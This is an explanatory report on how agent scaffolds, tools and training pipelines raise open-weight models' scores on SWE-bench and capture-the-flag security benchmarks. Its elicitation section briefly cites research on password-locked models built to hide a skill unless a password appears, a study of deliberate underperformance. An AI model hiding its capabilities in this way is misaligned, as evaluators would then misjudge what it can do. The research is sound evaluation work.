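# How agent scaffolds and tools change what open-weight models can do in software engineering and cybersecurity

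## What is an agent scaffold, and how is its contribution measured?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers that the developer sets during training and that stay fixed afterwards. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model, which is then called closed. Others publish the weights for anyone to download and run, and these models are called open-weight. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) recounts how models of both kinds have gone from completing lines of code to working as agents, which plan and act on a development environment through tools. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, which is the software that runs the model in a loop, gives it tools and manages the text it receives. Many writers call the scaffold a harness.

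### The model and the loop

Given a bug report, a model alone can write a plausible fix or a command that would find the faulty file, but it can't execute the command, read files missing from its input, or learn whether the fix works. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent systems (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), makes the same point: the model does not by itself determine what it can observe, which actions it may take, where the state of the work is stored, or how the system recovers from a failure. The scaffold determines all of these. It executes the model's command, adds the output to the model's input, and calls the model again.

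Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, a benchmark of security exercises, write one turn of the loop as three operations:

- Act: rₜ, aₜ = Act(mₜ)
- Execute: sₜ, oₜ = Execute(sₜ₋₁, aₜ)
- Update: mₜ₊₁ = Update(mₜ, rₜ, oₜ)

Here m is the memory that the model receives as input, r is its response, a is the action in that response, s is the state of the computer, and o is the observation that comes back. Only the first line uses the model's weights. Ordinary software does the rest, and it can be short. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, sketches a minimal version in about 90 lines of Python.

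A tool is an action that the scaffold lets the model take, such as running a shell command, editing a file or searching the web. The model outputs the tool's name and arguments, and the scaffold runs the tool. The 90-line sketch has four tools (a shell and three file operations). The scaffold in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) adds tools for searching the web and managing additional agents.

Researchers use the terms "scaffolding" and "harness" inconsistently. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) uses "scaffolding" only for what a developer assembles before the first prompt and "harness" for what runs afterwards, whereas *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) treats the words as synonyms. The distinction is hard to maintain in practice because scaffolds rebuild their prompts and tool lists while they run. It hardly matters for measurement, since a benchmark score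 reflects both the initial setup and what runs afterwards.

### One issue from start to finish

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues) presents a scaffold for repairing software. One of its runs concerned an issue in pylint, a program that checks Python code for errors. Pylint can report comments that start with tags the user chooses. A user had chosen "YES" and "???", but pylint reported only the comments starting with "YES".

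The scaffold began the run by putting the issue into the model's input, together with instructions and documentation for the available commands. It required the model to write a thought and a command at every turn. SWE-agent has no other planning mechanism, so the plan consists of the sentences the model writes before each command, which stay in its input for later turns. (The Cybench agent requires more, including a reflection and a running status of the task.) The model first planned to reproduce the bug. It created a small file with both tags in it and ran pylint, which confirmed the report.

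The model then searched for the responsible code. Its first two queries failed because the search utility interpreted the dashes in front of the option's name as the start of one of its own options. The scaffold returned the error messages to the model, which left out the dashes in its third query and got 24 matches. Without a loop, a model would have had only one try. SWE-agent also limits how much output the model sees. If a search finds more than 50 results, the search commands return none of them, only a message to narrow the query. The file viewer displays at most 100 lines at a time.

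The model next rewrote the expression that recognises tags. SWE-agent's edit command runs a syntax checker on every change. If a change would break the file, the command discards it and returns the error with a request to try again. The model then ran pylint again on its small file, and both tags appeared. It deleted the file and issued the submit command, and the scaffold then collected the changes into a patch.

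A run ends when the model submits its edits or exceeds its budget. Yang and colleagues allowed $4 per issue, and if a run exceeded that, whatever edits existed were submitted automatically. The full record of an attempt, including the model's outputs, its actions and the results of those actions, is called a trajectory.

Throughout the run, the scaffold also managed context by deciding how much of the growing record went back into the model's input. SWE-agent keeps the last five observations whole and collapses each older one into a single line. The Cybench agent keeps the initial prompt and the last three rounds. mini-SWE-agent, a stripped-down scaffold with a shell as its only tool, keeps everything, so the trajectory and the model's input are identical. The loop in *Agents' Last Exam* checks the record's length after every tool result and compacts the record once it passes a threshold.

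A subagent is another instance of a model that the main model gives part of the job, usually with a fresh context and fewer tools. In *SWE-Edit* (2026), for example, a subagent receives a whole file with a question about it and returns only the relevant line ranges, which keeps the rest of the file out of the main model's context. Delegation can also hurt performance. *LOCA-bench* (2026), a test of agents under growing contexts, reports that the closed model Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower inside its developer's agent framework than when run natively. On some tasks, the model started many subagents without giving them the tools they needed, then had to do the work itself with much of its context already used.

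### How the tasks are scored

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 real issues from 12 Python projects, each paired with the fix that the project's maintainers accepted. An agent receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, and submits a patch. The evaluator applies the patch and runs tests that the agent has not seen. At least one of these tests fails on the original code and passes with the accepted fix, so it checks whether the patch fixes the bug. The others (a median of 51 per task) pass on the original code and check whether the patch breaks anything else. The resolve rate is the share of issues for which every test passes. A half-finished fix, a fix that breaks something else and a missing patch therefore all count as the same failure (*Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, 2026).

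A patch can pass the tests without being correct. The pylint patch passed although its expression differed from the maintainers', and *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that 29.6% of passing patches behave differently from the reference fix under additional tests. Most scores now come from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 issues that human annotators checked for clear descriptions and sound tests, though later audits found defects there too. Another subset, SWE-bench Lite, has 300 issues.

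When an agent makes one attempt at each issue, the resolve rate estimates pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and Yang and colleagues use the two terms interchangeably. The SWE-bench leaderboard also accepts systems that make several attempts at an issue and review them before submitting one patch. Their resolve rates measure how often the whole procedure succeeds, rather than a single attempt.

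Capture-the-flag (CTF) security exercises have a simpler criterion. Each task contains a hidden string, the flag, which an agent can normally obtain only by finding and exploiting a weakness in a test system. The evaluator checks whether the submitted string matches the flag. Cybench took 40 such tasks from four professional-level competitions. It rates their difficulty by how long the fastest human team took, from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

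An all-or-nothing score gives little information when most attempts fail, so Zhang and colleagues also split each task into questions that lead up to the flag. In their worked example, a model answered four of the five questions correctly, including the last, which asks for the flag itself. It scored 4/5 on the questions and 1 on the task, but it had the questions as guidance, and only scores from unguided runs can be compared with ordinary CTF results.

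The rules vary between users of the same benchmark. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) ran 39 of the Cybench tasks, allowed three submissions per attempt and averaged over three independent runs. Averaging over runs still gives pass@1, but with less noise. Allowing three submissions makes each attempt easier, though not by much when the flag is a long string that nobody could guess.

A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent must carry out a multi-step attack from start to finish. A run is measured by how many steps the agent completed and whether it finished the attack. These measures can differ widely because an agent that completes most steps on average may never finish, so a headline number means little unless the reader knows which measure it uses.

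### Three comparisons

If an agent built on an open-weight model resolves more issues this year than last, its scaffold may have improved, its model weights may be new, or both. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which examines the code of 13 open-source coding scaffolds, argues that research on agents does not acknowledge this confound. Three comparisons should be kept separate.

One way to measure a scaffold's contribution is to run the same model with and without tools. On SWE-bench Lite, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo, a closed model, a selection of files and asked for a patch directly. It resolved 2.67% of issues this way and 11% when it worked in a loop with a plain Linux shell. The gain came from the software around the model, but tools were not the only difference between the two set-ups. The one without tools relied on a keyword retriever to choose the files, and Jimenez and colleagues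 had found that, at one common input length, such a retriever missed every file that needed changing in almost half of the tasks. The loop also used far more computation, costing an average of $1.46 per resolved issue, compared with $0.13 without tools.

Another method is to run the same model in two scaffolds. GPT-4 Turbo scored 11% in a plain shell and 18% in SWE-agent, which has purpose-built search and edit commands. This is the cleanest measure of scaffold design, but the result describes a particular pairing of model and scaffold, not the scaffold alone. When Zhang and colleagues tested two models in four scaffolds, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with a fuller terminal and with web search than in the standard set-up, while GPT-4o did worse.

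The remaining comparison is between a model's original weights and new weights trained for the work. Jimenez and colleagues found that CodeLlama, an open-weight model, typically answered with placeholders or unrelated code, so they trained it further on issues and their accepted fixes and named the result SWE-Llama. Any improvement over CodeLlama came from that training. Current developers similarly train planning, tool use and error recovery into the weights, and the resulting models may do well even in a very plain scaffold. Such results don't show how much a scaffold contributes, which can be isolated only by comparisons that hold the weights fixed.

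Sources disagree about how much the scaffold still contributes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, calls the scaffold the biggest single influence on SWE-bench Verified scores within the benchmark's set-up. Switching it changed the result by up to 11% for the closed GPT-5 and up to 15% for the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking. *Harness Engineering* conjectures, explicitly without proof, that a minimal scaffold around a leading model already achieves most of the possible performance, and that further gains depend on the model. The two positions are partly compatible, because Epoch AI adds that scaffolds matter most for weaker models. The developers of mini-SWE-agent dropped all of SWE-agent's special commands and kept only the shell, arguing that more capable models no longer need much of the older scaffolding. If they are right, the scaffold contributes less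 as models improve, and a figure from 2024 does not apply to a 2026 model.

Holding the weights fixed also takes care. Epoch AI ran several open-weight models through different hosting companies and got different scores for the same model on the same questions, partly because some hosts cut responses short or set lower length limits than they advertised. A scaffold can also change while keeping the same name. The maintainers of SWE-bench compare models by running them all in mini-SWE-agent, but they warn that results from its 1.x and 2.x releases may not be comparable. The older releases extract commands from the model's text, while the newer ones use a structured tool call.

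### Elicitation and open weights

Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model, through prompts, tools, scaffolds, a larger budget or further training. Testing a model with too little elicitation understates what it can do. These methods are not interchangeable. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) studied models built to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password, and measured how much of that skill further training could recover without the password. It cautions that elicitation by training does not provide an estimate of what tools or a scaffold would add.

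*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that when a scaffolded model succeeds, it is unclear whether the scaffold revealed a capability the model already had or supplied one it lacked. The distinction matters a great deal for a theory of what models know, but less for assessing what published weights make possible, since the user gets the combined system either way.

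Users can write scaffolds for a closed model, but every request passes through the developer's servers, and the developer can restrict tools, close an account or withdraw the model. The developer has no such control over weights that a user has already downloaded. The user can choose and change the prompt, the tools, the budget and the loop without anyone's consent. Getting started also takes little skill. The 1.x releases of mini-SWE-agent need only text from the model, so its developers advertise that it runs with "literally any model".

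*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* observes that scaffold code also changes much faster than models are retrained. One update can change which tools are available, how context is handled and when the loop ends. Developers who test an open-weight model at release can only use the scaffolds that exist then, but users will run the same weights in later ones.

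## What changed when language models were given tools to work on a codebase?

Researchers first tested language models on SWE-bench in October 2023, without giving them tools. By the end of 2024, several teams had built scaffolds with quite different designs, and resolve rates were many times higher. The papers introducing these designs reported SWE-bench scores for closed models, so the effect of tools on open-weight models of the period is harder to establish than their effect in general.

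### One prompt and one patch

A codebase in SWE-bench averages 438,000 lines, far more than a model could take in at once, so a program had to choose which files to show it. Jimenez and colleagues used BM25, a standard search formula, to rank files by the words they shared with the issue text. The program added as many of the top-ranked files to the prompt as would fit within a limit of 13,000, 27,000 or 50,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The prompt also contained instructions and an example patch. The model then wrote one patch, without opening another file or running anything.

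Claude 2, a closed model and the best of those tested, resolved 1.96% of the issues. The open-weight SWE-Llama resolved 0.70% at both 7 and 13 billion parameters. All of them did best at the shortest prompt limit. Raising the limit to 50,000 tokens increased the average share of the needed files in the prompt from about 30% to 51%, but the models were worse at picking out the relevant code, and Claude 2 fell to 1.22% and both SWE-Llama models to zero.

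To test how well the models wrote fixes without depending on search, Jimenez and colleagues also gave them exactly the files that the accepted fix had changed. Claude 2 then resolved 110 issues (4.8%), and the larger SWE-Llama, an open-weight model, came close with 91 (4.0%). SWE-Llama's training probably explains why it did so much worse with the files that BM25 retrieved. Every file in its training prompts had needed an edit, but many of the BM25 files did not.

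Even with perfect search, more than 95% of the issues remained unresolved. In one case, SWE-Llama edited the correct function in Sphinx, a documentation generator, but wrote code that worked only if a certain setting was on. A test with the setting off exposed the mistake, but SWE-Llama had no way to run tests. Many other patches couldn't be applied to the code at all, because they didn't follow the strict notation that a patch file uses for the lines it changes. On SWE-bench Lite, only 29.67% of GPT-4 Turbo's patches could be applied, compared with 38% for SWE-Llama, which had been trained on patches.

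### An interface designed for a model

SWE-bench's website presents SWE-agent as the first agent-based AI system for software engineering. In *Agentless*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) also count the commercial product Devin among the first. Guo and colleagues credit SWE-agent with the first empirical demonstration that interface design matters even when the model stays the same.

Yang and colleagues observed that programmers' tools suit people, who skim past irrelevant output. Every line that a command prints takes up space in a model's input and may distract the model. They therefore wrote a small set of commands with few options and short documentation. Each command completes a whole operation and returns a brief result.

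A model usually begins by searching. It has commands to find files by name and to search for a term across a directory or within a single file. The model then opens a file in the viewer, which numbers the lines and shows how many lie above and below the visible window. The model can scroll or jump to a given line. To edit the file, it gives the first and last lines to replace and the new text. In one example, the model replaced lines 404 to 407 of a 3,093-line file with a stricter condition in a single command, and the viewer then displayed the changed passage. In a plain shell, changing several lines takes either a series of commands or a rewrite of the whole file, and the shell prints nothing to confirm that the change worked.

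When an edit fails the syntax check, the model sees a carefully tested error message with the name of the error, the file as the edit would have left it, and the original code. When Yang and colleagues left out the name of the error, the model could misdiagnose its mistake. Without the rejected version, it repeated the same command more often, and without the original, it sometimes based its next edit on the faulty text. The check also makes some edits harder. To remove an argument from a function, a model must first remove every use of it in the body, or do everything in one edit, because the checker rejects the intermediate state.

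If a command produces no output, the scaffold also tells the model that the command ran successfully. If the model's response doesn't follow the required format, the scaffold returns an error message and asks again until it gets a valid response. It then removes all but the first of these error messages from the record.

Yang and colleagues removed or altered one part of the interface at a time and ran GPT-4 Turbo on the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite. With the complete interface, the model resolved 18.0% of the issues.

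| Part of the interface | Change | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Editor | No syntax check | 15.0% |
| Editor | No edit command | 10.3% |
| Search | No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search | Results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| File viewer | 30 lines at a time | 14.3% |
| File viewer | Whole file | 12.7% |
| Context | Full history kept | 15.0% |
| Context | No worked demonstration | 16.3% |

The editor mattered most. Without it, SWE-agent did no better than the agent with only a plain shell, which resolved 11% of issues. SWE-agent did worse with a search tool that showed matches one by one, as many editors do for people, than with no search commands at all, because the model kept asking for the next match until it had seen every one and used up its budget. The smaller differences deserve less weight, since 1.7 points on this benchmark is only five issues.

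The paper's headline gain of 10.7 points over the plain shell also needs a correction, because SWE-agent had a worked demonstration in its prompt and the shell agent did not. Without the demonstration, the shell agent resolved 7.33% of tasks. The gain is 7 points when both agents have the demonstration and about 9 when neither does. The demonstration added 3.7 points to the shell agent and 1.7 to SWE-agent, which fits the designers' idea that simple commands need less explaining.

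Figures that Xia and colleagues compiled from submitted patches suggest where the improvement over retrieval came from. GPT-4 Turbo's patches covered the correct files on 47.3% of the issues with BM25 and a single prompt, and on 61.0% in SWE-agent. The share of patches that covered the correct lines more than doubled, from 12.7% to 30.7%, and the resolve rate grew almost sevenfold. Most of the gain therefore came after the model had reached the right file, when it could read selectively, make an edit that was sure to apply, and run the result.

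### A fixed sequence in place of an agent

Xia and colleagues doubted that models were ready to direct their own work. They argued that models misuse complicated tools, choose poorly among many possible actions, and let one wrong step affect every later one. A run could take 30 or 40 turns, which also made it hard for a developer to find where it went wrong. Their system, Agentless, still calls a model many times, but ordinary code sets the order of the calls.

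Agentless first narrows down where to edit the code. The model is given the issue and the repository's tree of file names, and lists the files that probably need changes. A second search lists files by scoring how similar pieces of their code are to the issue. Agentless combines the two lists and keeps three files. The model is then given only the headers of the classes and functions in those files and picks the relevant ones. Finally, it uses their full code to choose the places to edit.

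For the repair, Agentless samples four sets of edit locations and has the model generate ten patches for each, 40 in total. For each patch, the model copies the original passage and writes its replacement, rather than using patch notation. The software then finds the copied passage in the code.

Agentless then selects one of the 40 patches. Existing tests can show whether a patch breaks something, but none covers the reported bug, so the model writes a new one. Agentless keeps the patches that break the fewest existing tests, then those that pass the new test, and submits the most common patch among those left. If no patch passes the new test, Agentless ignores that test. Agentless produced a test that reproduced the problem for 213 of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite, but only 94 of these tests passed when run on the accepted fix.

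With the closed model GPT-4o, Agentless resolved 32% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite, more than any open-source agent at the time, at an average cost of $0.70 per issue. Some commercial systems scored higher, up to 43%, but most released neither code nor trajectories. Xia and colleagues also read through the benchmark and found that 4.3% of the issue descriptions contained the exact fix and 10% lacked information needed to solve the problem. These flaws make rankings that depend on a few percentage points unreliable.

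*Agentless* showed that a system could do well without an agent, but it didn't show that a fixed sequence is better than a loop, because Agentless chose from 40 patches, while SWE-agent submits the result of a single run. *PatchPilot* (2025) describes the difference as one between human-based and agent-based planning. The human plan's weakness is that it can't return to an earlier step. If all 40 patches change the wrong function, Agentless still submits one of them, whereas an agent can read a failing test and return to its search.

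A fixed sequence of steps suits models that handle tools badly, because they only have to answer narrow questions. This approach was still in use in December 2025, when *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, evaluated software repair with a version of Agentless. That version simplified the search for the code to change so that the model could devote more of its reasoning to the repair.

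### Code as the action

OpenHands, which began as OpenDevin and was inspired by Devin, instead gave the model more freedom. Its default agent follows a design called CodeAct, from *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024). Many earlier agents had to choose a tool from a list and write each call in a fixed format. A CodeAct agent writes Python, which an interpreter runs, returning the output or error message to the model. One action can therefore contain a loop, a condition or several operations in sequence, and can use existing software packages. Models are also familiar with code because their training data contain a lot of it. Across the models tested in the paper, CodeAct mostly matched or beat actions written as text or in structured formats. It raised the success rate by up to 20 percentage points and needed up to 30% fewer actions.

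*OpenHands* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) built this into a general platform. The model can run Python or shell commands and operate a web browser, all inside an isolated container. The platform records every action and observation in chronological order and builds the model's next input from that record. Its designers added a ready-made function only where the model could not easily write the code itself, or where the function had to call another model. File editing met the first condition, so they adapted editing commands from Aider, another tool, and from SWE-agent, where editing commands had mattered most in tests.

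On SWE-bench Lite, OpenHands resolved 26% of issues with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 22% with GPT-4o. Agentless had reached 32% with the same version of GPT-4o, at less than half the cost per issue. However, Wang and colleagues wanted an agent that could handle many kinds of task, and they used the same one with an unchanged prompt for web browsing and question answering. mini-SWE-agent, which keeps only the shell, later relied even more on the model's own commands.

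### Open-weight models in the early scaffolds

Yang and colleagues tried open-weight models in SWE-agent without further training. They report that Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder performed poorly as agents, but give no scores. Some other closed models also performed poorly, so having open weights may not explain the result.

One obstacle was the size of the context window, the maximum length of a model's input and output together. Llama 3's was about 8,000 tokens, compared with 128,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Even the shortest BM25 prompts in SWE-bench were longer than that 8,000-token limit. An agent needs room for the instructions, the issue, perhaps a demonstration, and a record that grows with every turn. SWE-agent collapses older output to save space, but 8,000 tokens is still tight for a run that typically lasts a dozen turns or more, and the model loses access to material it has already read.

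Errors in commands were another obstacle, though the detailed data are for GPT-4 Turbo. On the full benchmark, 51.7% of its runs in SWE-agent contained at least one edit that the syntax checker rejected. When the model began an edit, it eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but after one failed attempt the chance fell to 57.2%. Runs then got stuck as the model repeatedly edited the same passage. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the unresolved runs on SWE-bench Lite, such chains of failed edits accounted for 23.4%. Wrong or overly narrow fixes accounted for about half.

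If one of the strongest models available got stuck this often, a model that made more mistakes per command would have got stuck disproportionately more often. As a rough illustration, suppose that a run needs 12 valid commands in a row and that mistakes are independent. A model that gets each command right 99% of the time would complete 89% of runs, while one that gets each right 95% of the time would complete 54%. Real scaffolds allow retries, so these figures exaggerate the penalty for a single mistake. But the fall from 90.5% to 57.2% shows that mistakes weren't independent, which increases the penalty.

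Open-weight models did poorly in scaffolds, but without tools, small ones could fix small, self-contained bugs about as well as GPT-4. Yang and colleagues collected results for the Python tasks in HumanEvalFix, a benchmark of such bugs. Two models with 6.7 billion parameters, both trained from DeepSeek Coder's open weights, fixed 49.4% and 57.9% of the bugs without tools, while GPT-4 fixed 47.0%. SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo fixed far more, 87.7%. That comparison is imperfect, because GPT-4 Turbo is a later model than GPT-4 and, as Wang and colleagues point out, SWE-agent's prompt included a complete demonstration on one of the benchmark's own bugs.

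### Whether the scaffolds favoured closed models

The SWE-bench results in the papers on SWE-agent, Agentless and OpenHands can't show whether early scaffolds helped closed models more than open-weight ones, because all the results come from closed models. A direct test would run an open-weight and a closed model with and without the same scaffold and compare the gains. A common explanation is that open-weight models gained less because they were too weak to use the scaffolds. Some closed models were also weak, and Wang and colleagues tested one of them, GPT-3.5, in OpenHands on several benchmarks. The table compares its scores with earlier results from simpler set-ups.

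| Benchmark | Model | Simpler set-up | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-Bench (machine-learning code) | GPT-4o | 26.2% | 76.5% |
| ML-Bench | GPT-4 Turbo | 22.1% | 58.8% |
| ML-Bench | GPT-3.5 | 11.0% | 13.2% |
| Gorilla APIBench (choosing software functions) | GPT-3.5 | 29.7% | 21.6% |
| AgentBench (operating-system tasks) | GPT-3.5 | 32.6% | 11.8% |
| ToolQA (questions that need tools) | GPT-3.5 | 36.8% | 2.3% |

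On ML-Bench, GPT-4o scored about 50 points higher in OpenHands than in the simpler set-up, which was a prompt with retrieved text. GPT-3.5 gained about 2 points on ML-Bench and did worse in OpenHands on the other three benchmarks. The two columns often use different versions of GPT-3.5, so the smaller differences are weak evidence, but the version alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 36.8% to 2.3%.

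The baselines on AgentBench and ToolQA were also agents that acted in a loop, so GPT-3.5 could use tools. It did badly with this particular scaffold, which offers a broad choice of actions and relies on code that the model writes from scratch. A scaffold designed around strong models could handicap a weak one, and a simpler scaffold could get better results from it. Low scores for open-weight models in scaffolds of this kind would therefore have been a poor guide to the best results those models could achieve.

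Results also differed more between strong and weak models than between closed and open ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were both closed. So was the smaller GPT-4o mini, which resolved only about 7% of SWE-bench Lite issues in OpenHands, less than a third of GPT-4o's score.

However, a model's score without tools did not reliably predict how much it gained from them. On the full SWE-bench with BM25 retrieval, Claude 3 Opus resolved 3.79% of issues and GPT-4 Turbo 1.31%. With SWE-agent, GPT-4 Turbo moved ahead, resolving 12.47% to Claude 3 Opus's 10.46%. Yang and colleagues had developed the interface for GPT-4 Turbo, adjusting the commands after inspecting its behaviour, which may explain some of the difference. Nobody had done this for Llama 3 or DeepSeek Coder, so their poor results reflect both their own limits and a scaffold built for another model.

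Stronger models did gain more from the elaborate scaffolds of 2024, and GPT-3.5's results make it plausible that weaker models' difficulty in using them was a major cause. Those results do not show how large the effect was for any open-weight model. The disadvantage was also not tied to having published weights, because it came from particular models' short context windows and little training with tool commands, both of which developers could change in the next release.

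## How did open-weight models become competent coding agents?

The open-weight models of 2024 had learned from large amounts of code, but little of it showed how someone works through an issue, such as which files they open, what they try next, and how they recover from an error. From late 2024, researchers began to produce records of this work in bulk and train open-weight models on them. They usually build tasks that a program can check, have a strong model attempt the tasks in a scaffold, keep the trajectories whose patches pass the tests, and train a smaller model to imitate those trajectories. Some then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts.

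### Building tasks and imitating a teacher

Suitable tasks were scarce at first. SWE-bench picked issues first and then had to get each old version of the code running, which takes a lot of manual work. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) got the code running first. They had SWE-agent install the current version of each Python project and run its tests, then spent about 7 minutes per project checking the installation steps by hand. Once they had 128 working projects, none of them from SWE-bench, they deliberately introduced bugs to create tasks.

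The bugs came from several sources. A language model inserted a mistake into a function, or rewrote the function from its description alone. A program made mechanical changes, such as removing a condition or swapping an operator. A model also reversed old pull requests (changes proposed to a project for its maintainers to review). The researchers kept a bug only if it broke at least one test that had passed before. About half of the candidates did. A model then wrote an issue report from the bug, one of the failing tests and the test output. This produced 50,137 tasks for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one person's work.

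The teacher was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model. Running in SWE-agent, it made 17,906 attempts at 8,686 of the tasks, and 6,457 attempts (36%) succeeded. Yang and colleagues kept at most three trajectories per task, 5,016 in total, because too many repeats of easy tasks made the student worse. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a trajectory of this kind costs about $0.52. At that rate, the final set alone would cost about $2,600, nearly twice the cost of the tasks.

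The student was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the student's weights so that, at each turn of a trajectory, it assigns a higher probability to the teacher's output. Before this training, the student resolved 6.8% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. Afterwards it resolved 40.2% in SWE-agent, with one attempt per issue. A student with 7 billion parameters reached 15.2%. The teacher scored 58.2% in the same scaffold.

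### Learning from rewards

A model trained to imitate a teacher model rarely does much better than the teacher. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks itself, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring outputs more likely. With executable tasks, the score can be whether the patch passes the tests. DeepSWE-Preview, for example, reached 42.2% through reinforcement learning without a teacher, starting from Qwen3-32B. Shen and colleagues point out that this approach needs a lot of infrastructure, because the model's code must run in isolated environments throughout training. A model that starts out too weak also fails on most attempts, so it has little to learn from.

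Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, avoided running any code during training. Their reward compares the model's patch with the one that the project's maintainers accepted:

- R = −1, if the answer breaks the required format
- R = the textual similarity of the two patches, from 0 to 1, otherwise

Each training step used 32 issues and sampled 16 answers to each. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, scores each answer by subtracting the average reward of the 16 answers to the same issue from its own reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of those 16 rewards. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely, with limits on how far the model can move in one step or drift from a reference copy.

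If all 16 answers earn the same reward, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from that issue. Wei and colleagues saw this effect when they tried a stricter reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. Real patches vary too much to match exactly, so the average reward stayed close to zero and the model learned less. Rewards from tests carry the same risk when the tasks are too hard. Similarity rewards, however, can score a correct fix badly if it differs from the maintainers' version.

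The training issues came from a collection of about 11 million public pull requests, which excluded the projects in SWE-bench. In early experiments, the model tried to edit every file it was shown, which had also hampered SWE-Llama. The researchers therefore included relevant files that needed no change in the training examples.

A model trained from Meta's open-weight Llama-3.3-70B scored 41.0% on SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-smith result was almost identical but came from very different conditions. The Llama-based model worked in a simplified version of Agentless that generated 500 patches per issue and used tests to select one. With 20 patches per issue, it scored 33.6%.

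A narrower experiment by Wei and colleagues better shows what the training changed. It supplied the files that needed editing and took one answer per issue. The original Llama fixed 5.4% of the issues, and the model trained with reinforcement learning fixed 34.8%. Much of the gain came from following the edit format, which the original model did in 12.2% of its answers and the trained model in 95.6%. Among correctly formatted answers, the original model succeeded more often (about 44% compared with 36%), though it may have managed the format mainly on easier issues. A version trained with supervised fine-tuning followed the format just as well but fixed only 29.6% of the issues, so reinforcement learning seems to have improved the fixes as well as the formatting.

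### Training data without tests

By 2026, some researchers no longer required training trajectories to pass any tests. The SERA team at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) had 32 GPUs and five researchers, according to Dettmers (2026), one of its members. It lacked the resources for a large test-running system, so it looked for parts of the procedure it could leave out.

SERA's data come from running a teacher twice. In the first run, the teacher receives a random function and a vague statement that it has a certain type of bug, and makes some change to the code. The teacher then describes that change as a pull request. In the second run, it sees only the description and tries to reproduce the change. If P₁ is the set of changed lines from the first run and P₂ the set from the second, their agreement is:

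r = |P₂ ∩ P₁| / |P₁|

A value of 1 means that the second patch contains every line of the first. The method doesn't require checking whether either patch works, so it can be used on any codebase, even one without tests.

Shen and colleagues then trained students on trajectories with different minimum values of r. With up to 7,400 trajectories, students trained without a minimum did about as well as those trained only on complete matches. The researchers suggest that even a failed attempt can demonstrate useful skills, such as turning an intention into an edit. Their evidence covers only imitation at that scale, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning could work without a reliable reward.

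The final model, SERA-32B, is Qwen3-32B fine-tuned on trajectories from the open-weight model GLM-4.6. It resolved 49.5% of SWE-bench Verified with a context limit of 32,000 tokens and 54.2% with 64,000. The team puts the cost of data and training together at $2,000 to beat earlier fully open projects and $9,000 to match the open-weight Devstral Small 2. The $9,000 figure and the claim that SERA is 57 times cheaper than SWE-smith at equal performance both come from extrapolating a curve.

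The same method can adapt a model to one codebase. For about $1,300, the team trained separate students on 8,000 trajectories each from Django, Sympy and Sphinx, three of the projects in SWE-bench. On Django issues, the student scored 52.2% and its teacher, GLM-4.5-Air, scored 51.2%. The Sympy student was also slightly ahead of the teacher, but the Sphinx student was behind, 37.1% to 43.5%. Both leads are small enough to be noise, so the 32-billion-parameter students roughly matched their 110-billion-parameter teacher on two of the three codebases. A company could do the same with private code that it would not send to a model provider.

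*From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger attempt at NVIDIA to reduce the need for working environments. Many projects depend on old or unusual software and never build correctly in a container, so earlier researchers had to discard them. In the first stage, SWE-Zero, the teacher was Qwen3-Coder-480B, another open-weight model, working in OpenHands. It could search and edit the code but not run it. It often tried to run code anyway, which led the researchers to discard 35% of its attempts. They also removed attempts that changed nothing, touched the test files or contained repeated editing errors. From more than a million attempts, they selected 300,000 trajectories covering 150,000 pull requests.

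The second stage, SWE-Hero, added 13,000 trajectories from environments where the teacher could run tests. Because this set was small, the researchers kept the failed attempts. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models on both stages in turn, and the 32-billion-parameter version resolved 62.2% of SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands, averaged over three runs. It reached 57.5% when trained on only the first stage and 55.7% when trained on only the second. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions reached 52.7% and 60.8%.

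The first stage made a bigger difference outside Python, even though all the training tasks were in Python. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 issues in other programming languages, the stage raised the score from 30.8% to 44.1%. In a separate test of the 14-billion-parameter model, increasing the number of pull requests from 4,000 to 150,000 raised the resolve rate on SWE-bench from 42.1% to 49.1%, but most of the gain came from the early increases.

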